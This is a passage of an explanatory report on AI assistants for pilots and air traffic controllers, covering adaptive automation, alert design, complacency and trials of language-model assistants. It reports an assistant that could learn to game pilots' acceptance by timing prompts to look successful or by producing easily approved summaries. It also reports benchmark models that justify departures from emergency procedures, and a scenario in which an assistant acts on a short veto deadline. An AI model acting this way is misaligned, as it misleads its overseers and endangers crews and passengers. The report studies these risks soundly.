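Icons had less of an advantage over text. Pilots rated icons significantly better for reducing how much they had to memorise, but most other ratings did not differ significantly. Among the more experienced pilots, accuracy was 87.2% with text, 85.8% with icons and 72.4% with sound alone. One of them said he was hardly looking at the icons, and that icons and radio phrases "feel like different languages". The icons also did not always follow the order of the spoken instruction.

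The trial also found no significant change in how steadily pilots held their speed or rate of descent. With only twelve pilots, it could have missed a small decline in performance. The researchers had also scripted the instructions on the display, so they were always correct. Speech recognition would make some mistakes, and a pilot could then read back the wrong altitude from the display.

These results support giving pilots a lasting visual copy of something they have already heard. They are weaker evidence for using an icon to alert pilots to a new problem, because the radio call had already drawn the pilot's attention to the message.

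### Highlighting, touch and light

A display can also direct attention by making the relevant instrument stand out. Schwerd and Schulte cite two studies in which software used eye tracking to decide which objects on a map to emphasise. This improved performance in a naval task in one study, and in the other it helped people supervising drones notice malfunctions and intruders sooner. In the cockpit, the evidence is mostly opinion, such as pilots' mixed reactions to the coloured boxes in *FOCUS*.

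A prompt by touch leaves pilots' ears free for the radio and their eyes free for the displays. In *Good Vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) had pilots in a simulator watch for unexpected changes in the automation. A vibration on the wrist helped them notice more of the changes, and sooner, than the usual visual indication did, without interfering with their other visual tasks. This is good evidence for touch as an alert, but a vibration can carry much less information than the words "check speed". Pilots would have to learn what each pattern meant or look at a display to find out.

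The unnoticed FOCUS wristband is consistent with this result, because it vibrated steadily in the background, while the vibration in Sklar and Sarter's study marked a specific event the pilot was waiting for. Slow changes in light, like the FOCUS breathing lights, may suit a long, quiet cruise, but they are a poor way to alert a busy pilot to something urgent.

The best form for a prompt changes during a flight. On the fast approach, the controller is talking and the pilot's eyes are busy, so a short vibration and a highlight around the airspeed might interfere less than a voice. Once the controller has finished, a spoken "speed" would be clearer. Radio traffic is one of the easier things to adapt prompts to, because an assistant can detect it far more reliably than it can detect overload from brain signals.

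## Feedback loops between pilot and assistant

An assistant that adapts to what the pilot is doing also changes what the pilot does next. If it takes over the radio, the pilot's workload falls, and the assistant may stop helping because the pilot no longer seems busy. Over months, a pilot who expects the assistant to notice excessive speed may check the speed less often. If the developers train the assistant on pilots' responses, these changes in pilots' behavior will eventually change the assistant too.

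### Help that switches itself off

Suppose an assistant rates the pilot's workload from 0 to 100 every ten seconds and takes over the radio whenever the rating is above 70. The pilot's workload is 80, and the radio accounts for 25 of that. When the assistant takes the radio, the rating drops to 55, which is below the threshold, so the assistant hands the radio back at the next check. The rating returns to 80 and the assistant takes the radio again. Control of the radio switches six times a minute, although nothing about the flight has changed.

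The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means switching help off at a lower threshold than the one for switching it on. But the gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the effect of the help. In this example, help switches on above 70 and removes 25 points, so the switch-off threshold has to be below 45.

| Help switches off below | Unaided workload at which the help flickers |
|---|---|
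| 70 | Between 70 and 95 |
| 50 | Between 70 and 75 |
| 40 | None |

With the lower threshold at 50, a pilot whose tasks add up to 80 keeps the help, because the rating stays at 55. If the tasks ease to 74, the rating with help is 49. The assistant then returns the radio, the rating jumps back to 74 and the flicker resumes. With the lower threshold at 40, the assistant returns the radio only once the tasks add up to less than 65, so the rating stays below 70. This works only if the designer has correctly estimated the help's effect. If the help removes 35 points instead of 25, the rating for a pilot whose tasks add up to 74 would drop to 39 and the flicker would return.

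An assistant with a task model can also avoid this loop by estimating what the workload would be without its help, which in this example is 80 throughout, and basing its decision on that estimate. A heart or brain sensor can measure only the pilot's present state, which already reflects the help.

Designers can also set a minimum duration for each setting. With a one-minute minimum, control of the radio switches between pilot and assistant at most once a minute. But this only slows the switching, and an overloaded pilot might wait almost a minute for help. So it makes sense to require a short wait before giving help and a longer one before withdrawing it.

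Prediction can prevent some of the remaining handovers. If the assistant expects the landing checklist and a change of radio frequency within two minutes, it can keep handling the radio through a brief lull. Advance notice gives the pilot time to prepare for a handover or refuse it, though it doesn't reduce the number of handovers. If the assistant hands back the radio without notice, a call could go unanswered because the pilot thinks the assistant is still handling the radio.

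### Switching a task by brain activity

In the 1990s, NASA researchers deliberately built such a loop. *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes a system that used EEG to estimate how engaged people were and switched a task between manual and automatic control accordingly. The best index of engagement was the power of the brain's beta waves divided by the combined power of its alpha and theta waves. Beta activity often increases with arousal, while theta activity tends to increase when attention is low.

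The researchers compared two ways of using the engagement index to control when the task was automated. Under negative feedback, the system automated the task when engagement rose and returned it to the person when engagement fell, which should keep engagement near a middle level. Under positive feedback, the system did the opposite, so a person whose engagement was falling got even less to do.

Pope and colleagues expected negative feedback to be stable and positive feedback to be unstable. Negative feedback stabilises the person's engagement, but it does so by changing the task often. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, notes that the six people in the original study had more switches under negative feedback and longer, more variable spells of manual or automatic control under positive feedback. A loop can therefore work as intended and still switch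 a task frequently between manual and automatic control.

Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 students, who used a joystick to track a target on a screen. The system updated the index every two seconds and responded to whether it was rising or falling, not to its level. The students alternated between four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback. With the best index, negative feedback again produced more switches than positive feedback, and the effect did not change over three 16-minute trials. Two other indices showed no consistent pattern.

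Tracking was slightly better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07, about 8% lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. But Freeman had performance data for only 18 of the students, and only for the periods when they were tracking by hand. The experiment also had no condition without switching, so positive feedback may have made tracking worse instead of negative feedback making it better. The size of the difference did not depend significantly on which index was used, even though only one index produced the expected switching, so it is less certain that better-regulated engagement caused the difference.

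A later NASA experiment tested whether the benefit came from the timing of the switches or just from having them. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) divided 36 people into three groups. In the first group, each person's own EEG controlled the switching. Each person in the second group received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, and the third group received a random sequence. The first group had lower tracking errors and lower NASA-TLX workload ratings than either of the other groups.

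This is much better evidence for adapting to the individual, but the finding has not held up consistently. In the similar experiment by Bailey and colleagues described earlier, students did no better than partners who received the same switches, and the mix of tasks was closer to flying than tracking alone. *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) cites a 1997 experiment in which adaptive allocation significantly improved performance only when workload was very low or very high. If that pattern holds, an assistant that keeps adjusting its help at moderate workload may interrupt the pilot without improving performance.

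These experiments mostly addressed boredom, not overload. Returning a task to a pilot whose attention is drifting may help them refocus, but engagement can also fall because of exhaustion or illness. Handing the controls to an exhausted or ill pilot would be dangerous, so such a system would need other evidence that the pilot was fit to take over.

### CODA's rules for changing the help

The fullest recent specification of such a loop comes from CODA, a European project that developed an assistant for air traffic controllers. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe three modes:

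- **Manual.** CODA monitors and informs, and the controller does the tasks.
- **Proactive-Light.** CODA offers to take a task, and the controller has to approve.
- **Proactive-Strong.** CODA starts to take a task and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

Three measures determine the mode: how complex the traffic is, how many routine tasks the controller has, and how much support the controller's mental state suggests is needed. CODA rates each as low, medium or high, scored 1, 2 or 3, both now and for the near future. It then combines the two scores:

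score = (weight for now × current level) + (weight for the future × predicted level)

The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, light traffic that CODA expects to become heavy scores 2, so CODA can offer help before traffic builds. During a short lull, a forecast of heavy traffic would keep the score from falling to 1. The highest of the three scores determines whether the mode should change.

CODA uses different thresholds for increasing and reducing its help. The score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time, which is at least as long for reducing help as for increasing it. Six ratings with three levels each give 729 combinations, too many for a controller to learn, so the designers also condensed them into a small decision tree that can supply a short reason, such as high predicted traffic.

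The controller is always responsible for separating aircraft. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to prevent a conflict, and it can't take over tasks for any flight in a suspected conflict. With these limits, an unnecessary mode change should do little direct harm. Similarly, a cockpit assistant's mode could affect routine radio calls but never who flies the approach.

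Sensor failures could still cause flicker. CODA may use its strongest mode only when confidence in its estimate of the controller's mental state is high enough, and the published rules give the same confidence threshold for entering and leaving that mode. A poorly connected electrode could therefore make confidence cross the threshold repeatedly, withdrawing help each time it fell, even during heavy traffic. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving the mode would reduce this risk.

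### What controllers wanted, and what the trial found

Two experienced controllers who reviewed the final design wanted about five minutes' notice of changes, because they plan that far ahead. One comment was that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". They also thought five seconds was much too short to veto a task and suggested 10 or 15. They wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it.

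Pilots often have less time than this. An airliner at 900 feet, descending at 700 feet a minute, is less than 80 seconds from the runway. A five-minute preview is possible in cruise, but for the approach, a pilot and an assistant would have to settle who does what before the descent and keep to that arrangement unless something goes wrong.

Four controllers tried CODA in a realistic simulation in March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes scenarios in which traffic built up gradually, eased off or peaked twice. The prototype had two settings. In one, the controller approved each flight the AI would manage. In the other, CODA assigned flights to the AI, and the controller could take them back.

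Stress and fatigue fell, vigilance and situational awareness improved, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. This more specific result does not support a CODA project news item that lists workload among the improvements, or the claim by Causse and colleagues that the system can effectively balance workload.

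If monitoring the assistant takes the pilot almost as much work as the assistant saves, the workload rating may hardly move, and the assistant could keep taking over more tasks without relieving the pilot. Bonelli does not report how often CODA changed its settings, so the trial offers no evidence on whether the thresholds and waiting times prevented flicker.

CODA's users are air traffic controllers, not pilots. A controller can hand one flight to the AI and keep the others, but a pilot flies a single aircraft, whose speed, height and configuration all affect each other. This makes it harder for a pilot to hand over part of the work without having to watch it closely.

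### The stall warning on Air France flight 447

An alert can also mislead a pilot by how it responds to the controls. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, explains how the stall warning behaved.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and lost speed, and it stalled. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. To recover, the crew had to lower the nose.

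The stall warning depended on sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. When the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treated those angles as invalid, partly to prevent false warnings. The aircraft was falling with its nose so high that the measured speed dropped below this limit, so the warning stopped even though the stall had worsened. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning returned.

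To the pilot, the right action seemed to set off the alarm. Each part of the warning logic had a reasonable purpose, but together the parts gave the crew misleading feedback. The BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

This behaviour was probably not the main reason the crew failed to recover. They had not responded correctly during the 54 seconds when the warning was working, and neither pilot mentioned the warning. The BEA also identified other misleading cues, including a display that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. But the warning's return could only have made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening.

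An AI co-pilot should distinguish between a problem that has ended and one it can no longer measure. If the assistant loses the data behind a serious alert, it could keep the alert on, mark it as unconfirmed and cancel it only when valid readings show that the danger has passed. This would sometimes prolong a false alert, but that is a smaller risk than a stall warning that stops during a stall. Simulator tests should also include the correct recovery from each problem, to check that the recovery never restarts an alert that has stopped.

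### What pilots learn over many flights

Complacency (failing to check automation that seems reliable) creates a slow feedback loop. When the assistant performs well, the pilot checks it less, finds fewer of its errors, and so sees even less reason to check.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured complacency in a 1993 experiment in which 24 people tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored a third task. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. In a second experiment, different participants who had only the monitoring task detected failures well under both conditions. Complacency in these experiments therefore seems to come from dividing attention between tasks, as pilots must, and not simply from boredom.

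Giving an automated task back to the pilot for a while can help them notice later automation failures. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who did the automated task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed than people who had never taken over. An assistant could offer similar periods of manual work during a quiet cruise. This is a reason to withdraw help even when the pilot hasn't asked the assistant to, provided that the pilot gets notice.

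Using EEG to switch tasks might also help some people stay aware. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own brain signals controlled the switching. But they did not perform significantly better, so it is unclear how much this would help in a cockpit.

Pilots can also learn to trust an assistant too little, as some did after needless alerts in Schwerd and Schulte's trial. If the assistant escalates when its prompts are ignored, a pilot who has learned to ignore it will get more and stronger interventions. Many of those will be needless too, giving the pilot more reason to distrust it.

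A pilot should trust an assistant only as much as its performance justifies. Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS was generally appropriate in the field study described earlier, perhaps partly because the system rarely acts and its purpose is easy to understand. An assistant that gives advice throughout a flight is harder to judge. One of CODA's controllers said, "You don't want to lose time by checking", but without some checking, nobody would notice when the assistant was wrong. A simulator session could measure how well a pilot's trust matches the assistant's performance by including both good and bad advice and counting how often the pilot follows each.

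Long use of automation can affect pilots' skills as well as their attention. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

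AI co-pilots often help with this kind of thinking. An assistant that spots inconsistent readings and plans the next step could leave the pilot's manual skills intact but weaken the judgement needed to notice that the assistant is wrong. The study tested pilots used to conventional automation, so it can't show how large that effect would be.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies of other uses of AI that link sustained use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. It recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. For pilots, that could mean simulator sessions in which the assistant is off and the instructor grades decisions as well as handling. CODA's controllers also favoured moderate use of their assistant to keep their skills.

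### Learning from the prompts that pilots accept

Developers could use records of pilots' responses to improve an assistant. The easiest signal to collect is whether the pilot followed a prompt or advice, but a pilot may follow a prompt that made no difference or reject one that would have prevented an accident.

The invented figures below compare two interventions on fast approaches, each given 100 times.

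| | "Check speed" when the pilot is already slowing down | Advice to go around |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot does what the assistant suggested | 95 | 40 |
| Pilot would have done so anyway | 94 | 10 |
| Extra corrections because of the assistant | 1 | 30 |

An assistant trained to maximise acceptance would give more useless prompts and fewer useful ones. It could also learn to wait until the pilot had begun to correct a problem, since a prompt at that moment is almost certain to look successful. The measure of benefit should be the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention.

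Acceptance data also leave out the times when the assistant was silent. If it never prompts about a particular mistake, pilots have nothing to accept or reject, and developers cannot tell from the data that a prompt is missing.

Complacency makes the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues, who write about AI agents in general, describe how a tired supervisor may approve plans without examining them. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which further discourages scrutiny. The argument is theoretical, but it applies readily to an assistant whose pilots accept advice more often as they get tired. If acceptance counted as success, the assistant would appear to perform best when pilots were least able to catch its mistakes.

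Mitchell and colleagues suggest several better signals, which airlines could adapt:

- **Review time.** If pilots approve complicated diversions as quickly as simple ones, they may not be checking them.
- **Override patterns.** A pilot who rejects less and less advice as a long duty day goes on may be tiring, even if the advice hasn't improved.
- **Requests for information.** Pilots should normally ask for more detail when more is at stake.
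- **Planted errors.** An instructor can insert bad advice and see whether the pilot catches it. This belongs in a simulator, since nobody should plant errors in a real flight.
- **Audits.** Experienced pilots can review recordings afterwards and judge whether the assistant was right, whatever the crew did.

None of these is enough alone. A pilot may approve a plan quickly because it is obviously good, and may reject one because of something the assistant couldn't see, as when pilots ignore a collision warning because they have the other aircraft in sight. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that any measure can stop being useful once people are judged by it. For example, pilots who knew their airline tracked review time could wait before pressing the button.

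When a decision allows a minute or two, the pilot could choose before seeing the advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop the advice from anchoring the person's judgement. It would also record the pilot's unaided choice, which acceptance data omit. A fast approach leaves no time for this, so developers would have to estimate the prompt's benefit from simulator trials that randomly give or withhold it.

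An assistant that learns between flights would be safer than one that learns during them. Developers could replay old flights through a new version, check that it had not simply become more agreeable, and tell pilots what had changed. Otherwise a pilot might discover during an approach that a prompt they expect no longer comes.

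## Whether the assistant's advice is worth the pilot's attention

A pilot can check a prompt about speed in a second by looking at the airspeed. Advice about an unfamiliar fault takes much longer to check, and many developers now hope to offer such advice using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Checking everything the assistant suggests may take more attention than the advice saves, but nobody will catch the wrong answers if the pilot doesn't check.

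### What language models add

Most of the assistants described so far handle only the problems their designers foresaw. A language model can answer questions in ordinary language, search manuals hundreds of pages long, and suggest a common cause for faults that look unrelated.

Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe an assistant of this kind, which they built at Stanford University for a simulated Airbus A320. It works in four steps:

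1. Before the flight, software splits the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. During the flight, the assistant stays silent until the aircraft's own master warning or master caution comes on, or the pilot asks for help.
3. It then collects the flight data, the fault messages, the weather and runways at nearby airports, and the ten manual passages that best match the situation.
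4. A language model, GPT-4o, turns all this into brief advice, and the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It is meant to reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes produce from their training alone.

Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two simulated emergencies. In the first, a fuel imbalance developed during cruise, and the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports within reach. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The assistant advised the pilot to land anyway, because more systems might fail if the flight continued.

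All three pilots valued the help with choosing an airport and wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing. Those who followed its advice resolved the situation sooner, but three pilots is a very small sample, and a quick decision isn't necessarily a good one. The hydraulic failure also shows a timing problem. The assistant's text appears when the master warning comes on, so a pilot on final approach has to read it while landing.

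### What it costs to check an answer

Suppose a pilot needs 90 seconds to find a procedure in the manual. The assistant answers in 5 seconds but is wrong one time in ten. A careful pilot checks every answer and goes back to the manual after a wrong one, which on average takes:

time = answer + check + (error rate × manual search)

If the assistant shows the relevant page, the check might take 20 seconds, for a total of 5 + 20 + 9 = 34 seconds. If the pilot has to find the page unaided, the check might take 80 seconds, which brings the total to 94 seconds, slightly longer than with no assistant. Showing the page therefore saves 60 seconds, while halving the error rate would save only 4.5.

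These figures are invented, but they suggest that making advice easier to check can save a careful pilot more time than making it more accurate. Accuracy matters much more for a pilot who has no time to check.

Showing the pilot a page helps only if it applies to the situation. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated an assistant's answers to five tactical questions. Average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 with three different language models, and the pilots found the assistant fast enough. Its main weakness was the relevance of the passages it retrieved. A genuine page that doesn't apply could mislead a hurried pilot more than no page would.

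### Wrong advice before two simulated crashes

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested two kinds of assistant with 23 pilots in a simulator at MIT. One group had a chat assistant that answered questions by voice or text. It used Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024, and could search the aircraft's manuals, flying videos and airport information. The other group had LISA, which compares the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and gives short alerts without waiting for a question.

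The pilots had to take off in a fully loaded single-engine aircraft from a mountain airport in extreme heat. In the first scenario, the engine turned at only 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right choice was to abandon the takeoff. In the second, the engine worked normally, but pilots had to choose the safer runway, keep the flaps up and climb without losing too much speed. They had two attempts at the second scenario.

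| Outcome | Chat assistant | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot avoided taking off with the faulty engine | 0% | 80% |
| Pilot climbed safely above the mountains | 36% | 100% |

After the first scenario, nine of the 11 pilots with the chat assistant stopped using it. Many found its answers too long. The other two used it in the second scenario, got wrong advice about the flaps, and crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but this aircraft did not in those conditions.

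The advice probably contributed to the two crashes, since it reduced the aircraft's performance and confirmed an assumption that many pilots already held. But five of the nine pilots who didn't use the assistant also crashed, so these two might have crashed without it. The assistant gave this answer even though it could search the aircraft's manual, which is more worrying because it shows that supplying the right document doesn't guarantee that a language model will follow it.

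LISA may have done better in the first scenario because it offered help unprompted, more than because its advice was accurate. A pilot who hasn't noticed the low engine speed has no reason to ask about it, so an assistant that only answers questions can't help. The comparison also favours LISA because the scenarios recreated the kind of accident it draws on. The study had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether the chat assistant did more harm than good overall.

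### AeroCopilotBench

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models carry out emergency procedures by themselves. Its 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire, are set in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, reading instruments and setting switches in a simulated cockpit while an imaginary captain flies.

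The simulation puts out a fire only after the model has taken the necessary actions, not when the model declares it out. A run succeeds if the model meets every goal and never breaks a safety rule. A violation counts even if the model later puts the switch back. The goals and the 259 safety rules come from the aircraft's handbooks. Each of 12 models attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs.

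| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs with no safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (best open-weight model) | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (lowest score) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

About two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as putting out the fire, but left other parts of the procedure undone. Another 32% missed at least one critical goal. Only 1% met every goal but broke a safety rule.

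Omissions are hard for a pilot to catch because every step the assistant does mention may be correct. In 88% of the cases where the best model left out a step, it had carried out that step in another attempt at the same task. This suggests that the model often had the knowledge but didn't apply it consistently. Ordinary software that ticks off each item on the official checklist could catch many of these omissions.

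Some failures were more dangerous. In one electrical fire, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, which kept the fire burning. The fire warning stayed on through five more checks. The model's explanation was that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things", and it then opened the cabin vents and restored the power.

Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs by four of the models and found that in 39% the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. Several models gave the same reasons. For example, three closed the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment, to starve an engine fire of air, although the Piper's handbook calls for opening it. A pilot who doesn't remember the procedure could easily find the model's reason convincing.

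The models earned these scores from memory, with no emergency procedures or checklists to consult, and were instructed to act without asking the captain questions. A human pilot monitoring would normally read the checklist aloud, and no human pilots took the test for comparison. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current models could probably score above 72.6%. Repeating the test with the handbook supplied would show how many of the failures come from relying on memory, though the flap advice in the MIT study suggests that some would remain.

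The failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. If a model with a 72.6% success rate were equally likely to fail at any task, it would succeed three times in a row on only 38% of them, not the observed 53.4%. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 97% of runs that involved shutting down a failed engine on the Piper, but in only 8% of those with an engine fire in flight. A developer could use results like these to limit an assistant to the procedures it performs reliably, but a pilot would then have to remember which ones.

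### Trials in a Learjet and an airline simulator

The Stanford laboratory behind LeRAAT has also tested an emergency assistant in a real aircraft, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes an iPad assistant that searches checklists and manuals when a pilot notices something wrong, such as a warning light. The researchers first used a full-motion simulator for failures too dangerous to stage in flight. Then 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without.

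The team set out to measure workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed failures that were hard to interpret. One tester said the flights also helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what they asked next. In January 2026, the researchers were still analysing the results but had already built a new version that talks to the pilot and can process images.

A comparison like this is most useful if the team varied which scenario came with the assistant, because one scenario may have been easier. We may also learn little from it about how pilots handle wrong advice. If the assistant were wrong 5% of the time and each pilot relied on one answer, the 24 flights would include only about one mistake.

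The European JARVIS project has tested a broader assistant called AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed. DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, describes a study with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Each pilot flew three situations with the assistant and the same three without it:

- **Taxi and takeoff.** AIR-DA followed the pilot's conversation with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances.
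- **Cruise.** It supported the pilot's awareness of the situation and decisions about the rest of the flight.
- **Arrival.** It helped prepare for the landing.

The researchers tracked the pilots' gaze, recorded their strategic decisions, and assessed workload and situational awareness. They also asked the pilots how much they trusted the assistant. One aim was to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. When DLR described the study in November 2025, the researchers had not yet evaluated the data.

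Recording decisions was a good choice, because pilots can like an assistant that makes their decisions worse. However, comparing flights with and without AIR-DA can't by itself show how much explanation is best. That would require giving different pilots different amounts. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project aimed to bring AIR-DA to technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory, well short of readiness for airline use.

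### What pilots can use in 2026

Siff's *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (2026) reports that more than a dozen companies are working on AI products for the cockpit, and that some are already selling them for light aircraft. PilotGPT, for example, combines a language model with weather, airport data, aircraft documents and planning tools. iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?* discusses it mainly as a way to prepare for a flight, when the pilot has time to check the answers. PilotGPT's *Aviation-GPT AI Built for Pilots* also advertises answers to questions during the flight, but it is a vendor's product description and doesn't show that pilots fly more safely with the product.

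For larger aircraft, the evidence comes from trials and company announcements. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 14 airline pilots tried a "Virtual Co-Pilot" in a simulator, and the researchers saw great potential for reducing workload. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that partners in the DARWIN project have flown a digital co-pilot, though in a light aircraft. Merlin Labs is flight-testing autonomy software for US military aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. In May 2026, Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral, and the planned work includes pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026).

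### Short reasons or full explanations

Many pilots want to know why an assistant recommends something. *AI in Civil Aviation*, a position paper from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), says people must be able to understand and verify how AI reached its output. Pilots who tried HARVIS made a similar point about go-around alerts.

Research on DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System gives this view some support. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) found that by their second session, pilots who got more explanatory detail felt better informed about how far to trust the system. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of the display and found that the more transparent one didn't necessarily make pilots trust the system more, but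 helped them judge whether their trust was appropriate. This is better than simply raising trust, which would be harmful if the advice were poor. However, pilots who feel able to judge an assistant may still miss its mistakes.

Explanations also take effort to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators did a set of laboratory tasks while automation took over some of the work. In two of the four sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why. This information significantly raised workload but did not significantly increase trust, and the aviators understood the situation better without it.

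In two sessions the aviators decided whether to hand over a task, and in the other two the system forced the handover. They understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately when they made the choice. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the pilot's consent, hiding explanations by default, and showing them on demand or only in certain phases of flight.

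This is good evidence that explanations have drawbacks, but the experiment didn't test much of their benefit. The display explained why the automation was taking over a task, so the aviators had no diagnosis or airport recommendation to check. Letting pilots request explanations may not fully solve the problem, because a pilot in an emergency may be too busy to ask, and having the choice did not improve accuracy in the study by Tatasciore and colleagues.

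Requiring advice to be easy for pilots to understand may make it less accurate. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, trained three models to predict which of three diversion airports pilots would prefer. The most readable model used simple if–then rules, such as a minimum amount of fuel and a maximum crosswind, and was right 78% of the time. A model with more complicated rules reached 86%, higher than the 82% reached by the least readable model, a neural network. These figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers generated all 7,140 training and test cases from pilots' rankings in just 12 scenarios.

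A longer explanation from a language model can make bad advice more persuasive. The handbook's instruction is to open the vents only once the fire is out, but four models in AeroCopilotBench gave a sensible-sounding reason for opening them while the fire warning was still on, which was to clear the smoke. Quoting the instruction would have exposed the mistake, whereas more of the model's reasoning might not have. A short quotation from the procedure is also quicker to read, and it gives the pilot something independent to check the advice against.

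The right length for an explanation also depends on how much time the pilot has. Reading 60 words takes about 15 seconds, which is too long on a fast approach, where a pilot can use little more than "go around, speed". A pilot choosing a diversion airport during cruise may have several minutes, enough to compare the runways, weather and fuel behind a recommendation.

To decide between short and full explanations, researchers would need to give pilots the same mixture of right and wrong advice in several forms: the recommendation alone, with a short reason, with the relevant line of the handbook, or with a full explanation. They would measure how often pilots followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice, how long each decision took, and how many radio calls or flying errors the pilots missed while reading. A full explanation is worth its length only if it helps pilots reject more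 wrong advice than the handbook line does, without making them miss more radio calls or flying errors.

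## Human supervision in aviation rules and in flights with one pilot

A clear explanation helps only if the pilot can still act on it. The captain remains responsible for the flight no matter how much the assistant does. But to supervise an assistant, a pilot has to know what it is doing, have time to judge whether that is right, and be able to stop it.

Suppose a passenger becomes seriously ill during cruise. The assistant chooses an airport, loads the route and announces that it will turn the aircraft in ten seconds unless the pilot refuses. The display names the airport but doesn't show that the weather report the assistant used is two hours old. Fog has since closed the airport, but the pilot doesn't know this and sees no reason to refuse. Even with the latest report on the screen, the pilot could miss the ten-second deadline while talking to the cabin crew. A pilot who presses "cancel"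 in time may find that the assistant has already arranged the diversion with air traffic control, and that the controller has given the aircraft's old altitude to another flight.

The pilot is formally in command throughout. If the assistant only recommended the diversion, the pilot would have no deadline to miss and nothing to undo, but could still accept the wrong airport.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) recognises this problem in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking developers whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal situations as well as normal ones.

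### Europe's four levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work with the user. The table applies these levels to the fast approach described earlier.

| Level | What the AI does | Example on the fast approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, without dealing with the user or influencing decisions | Records the excess speed for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Gives a prompt ("check speed") or advice ("go around") |
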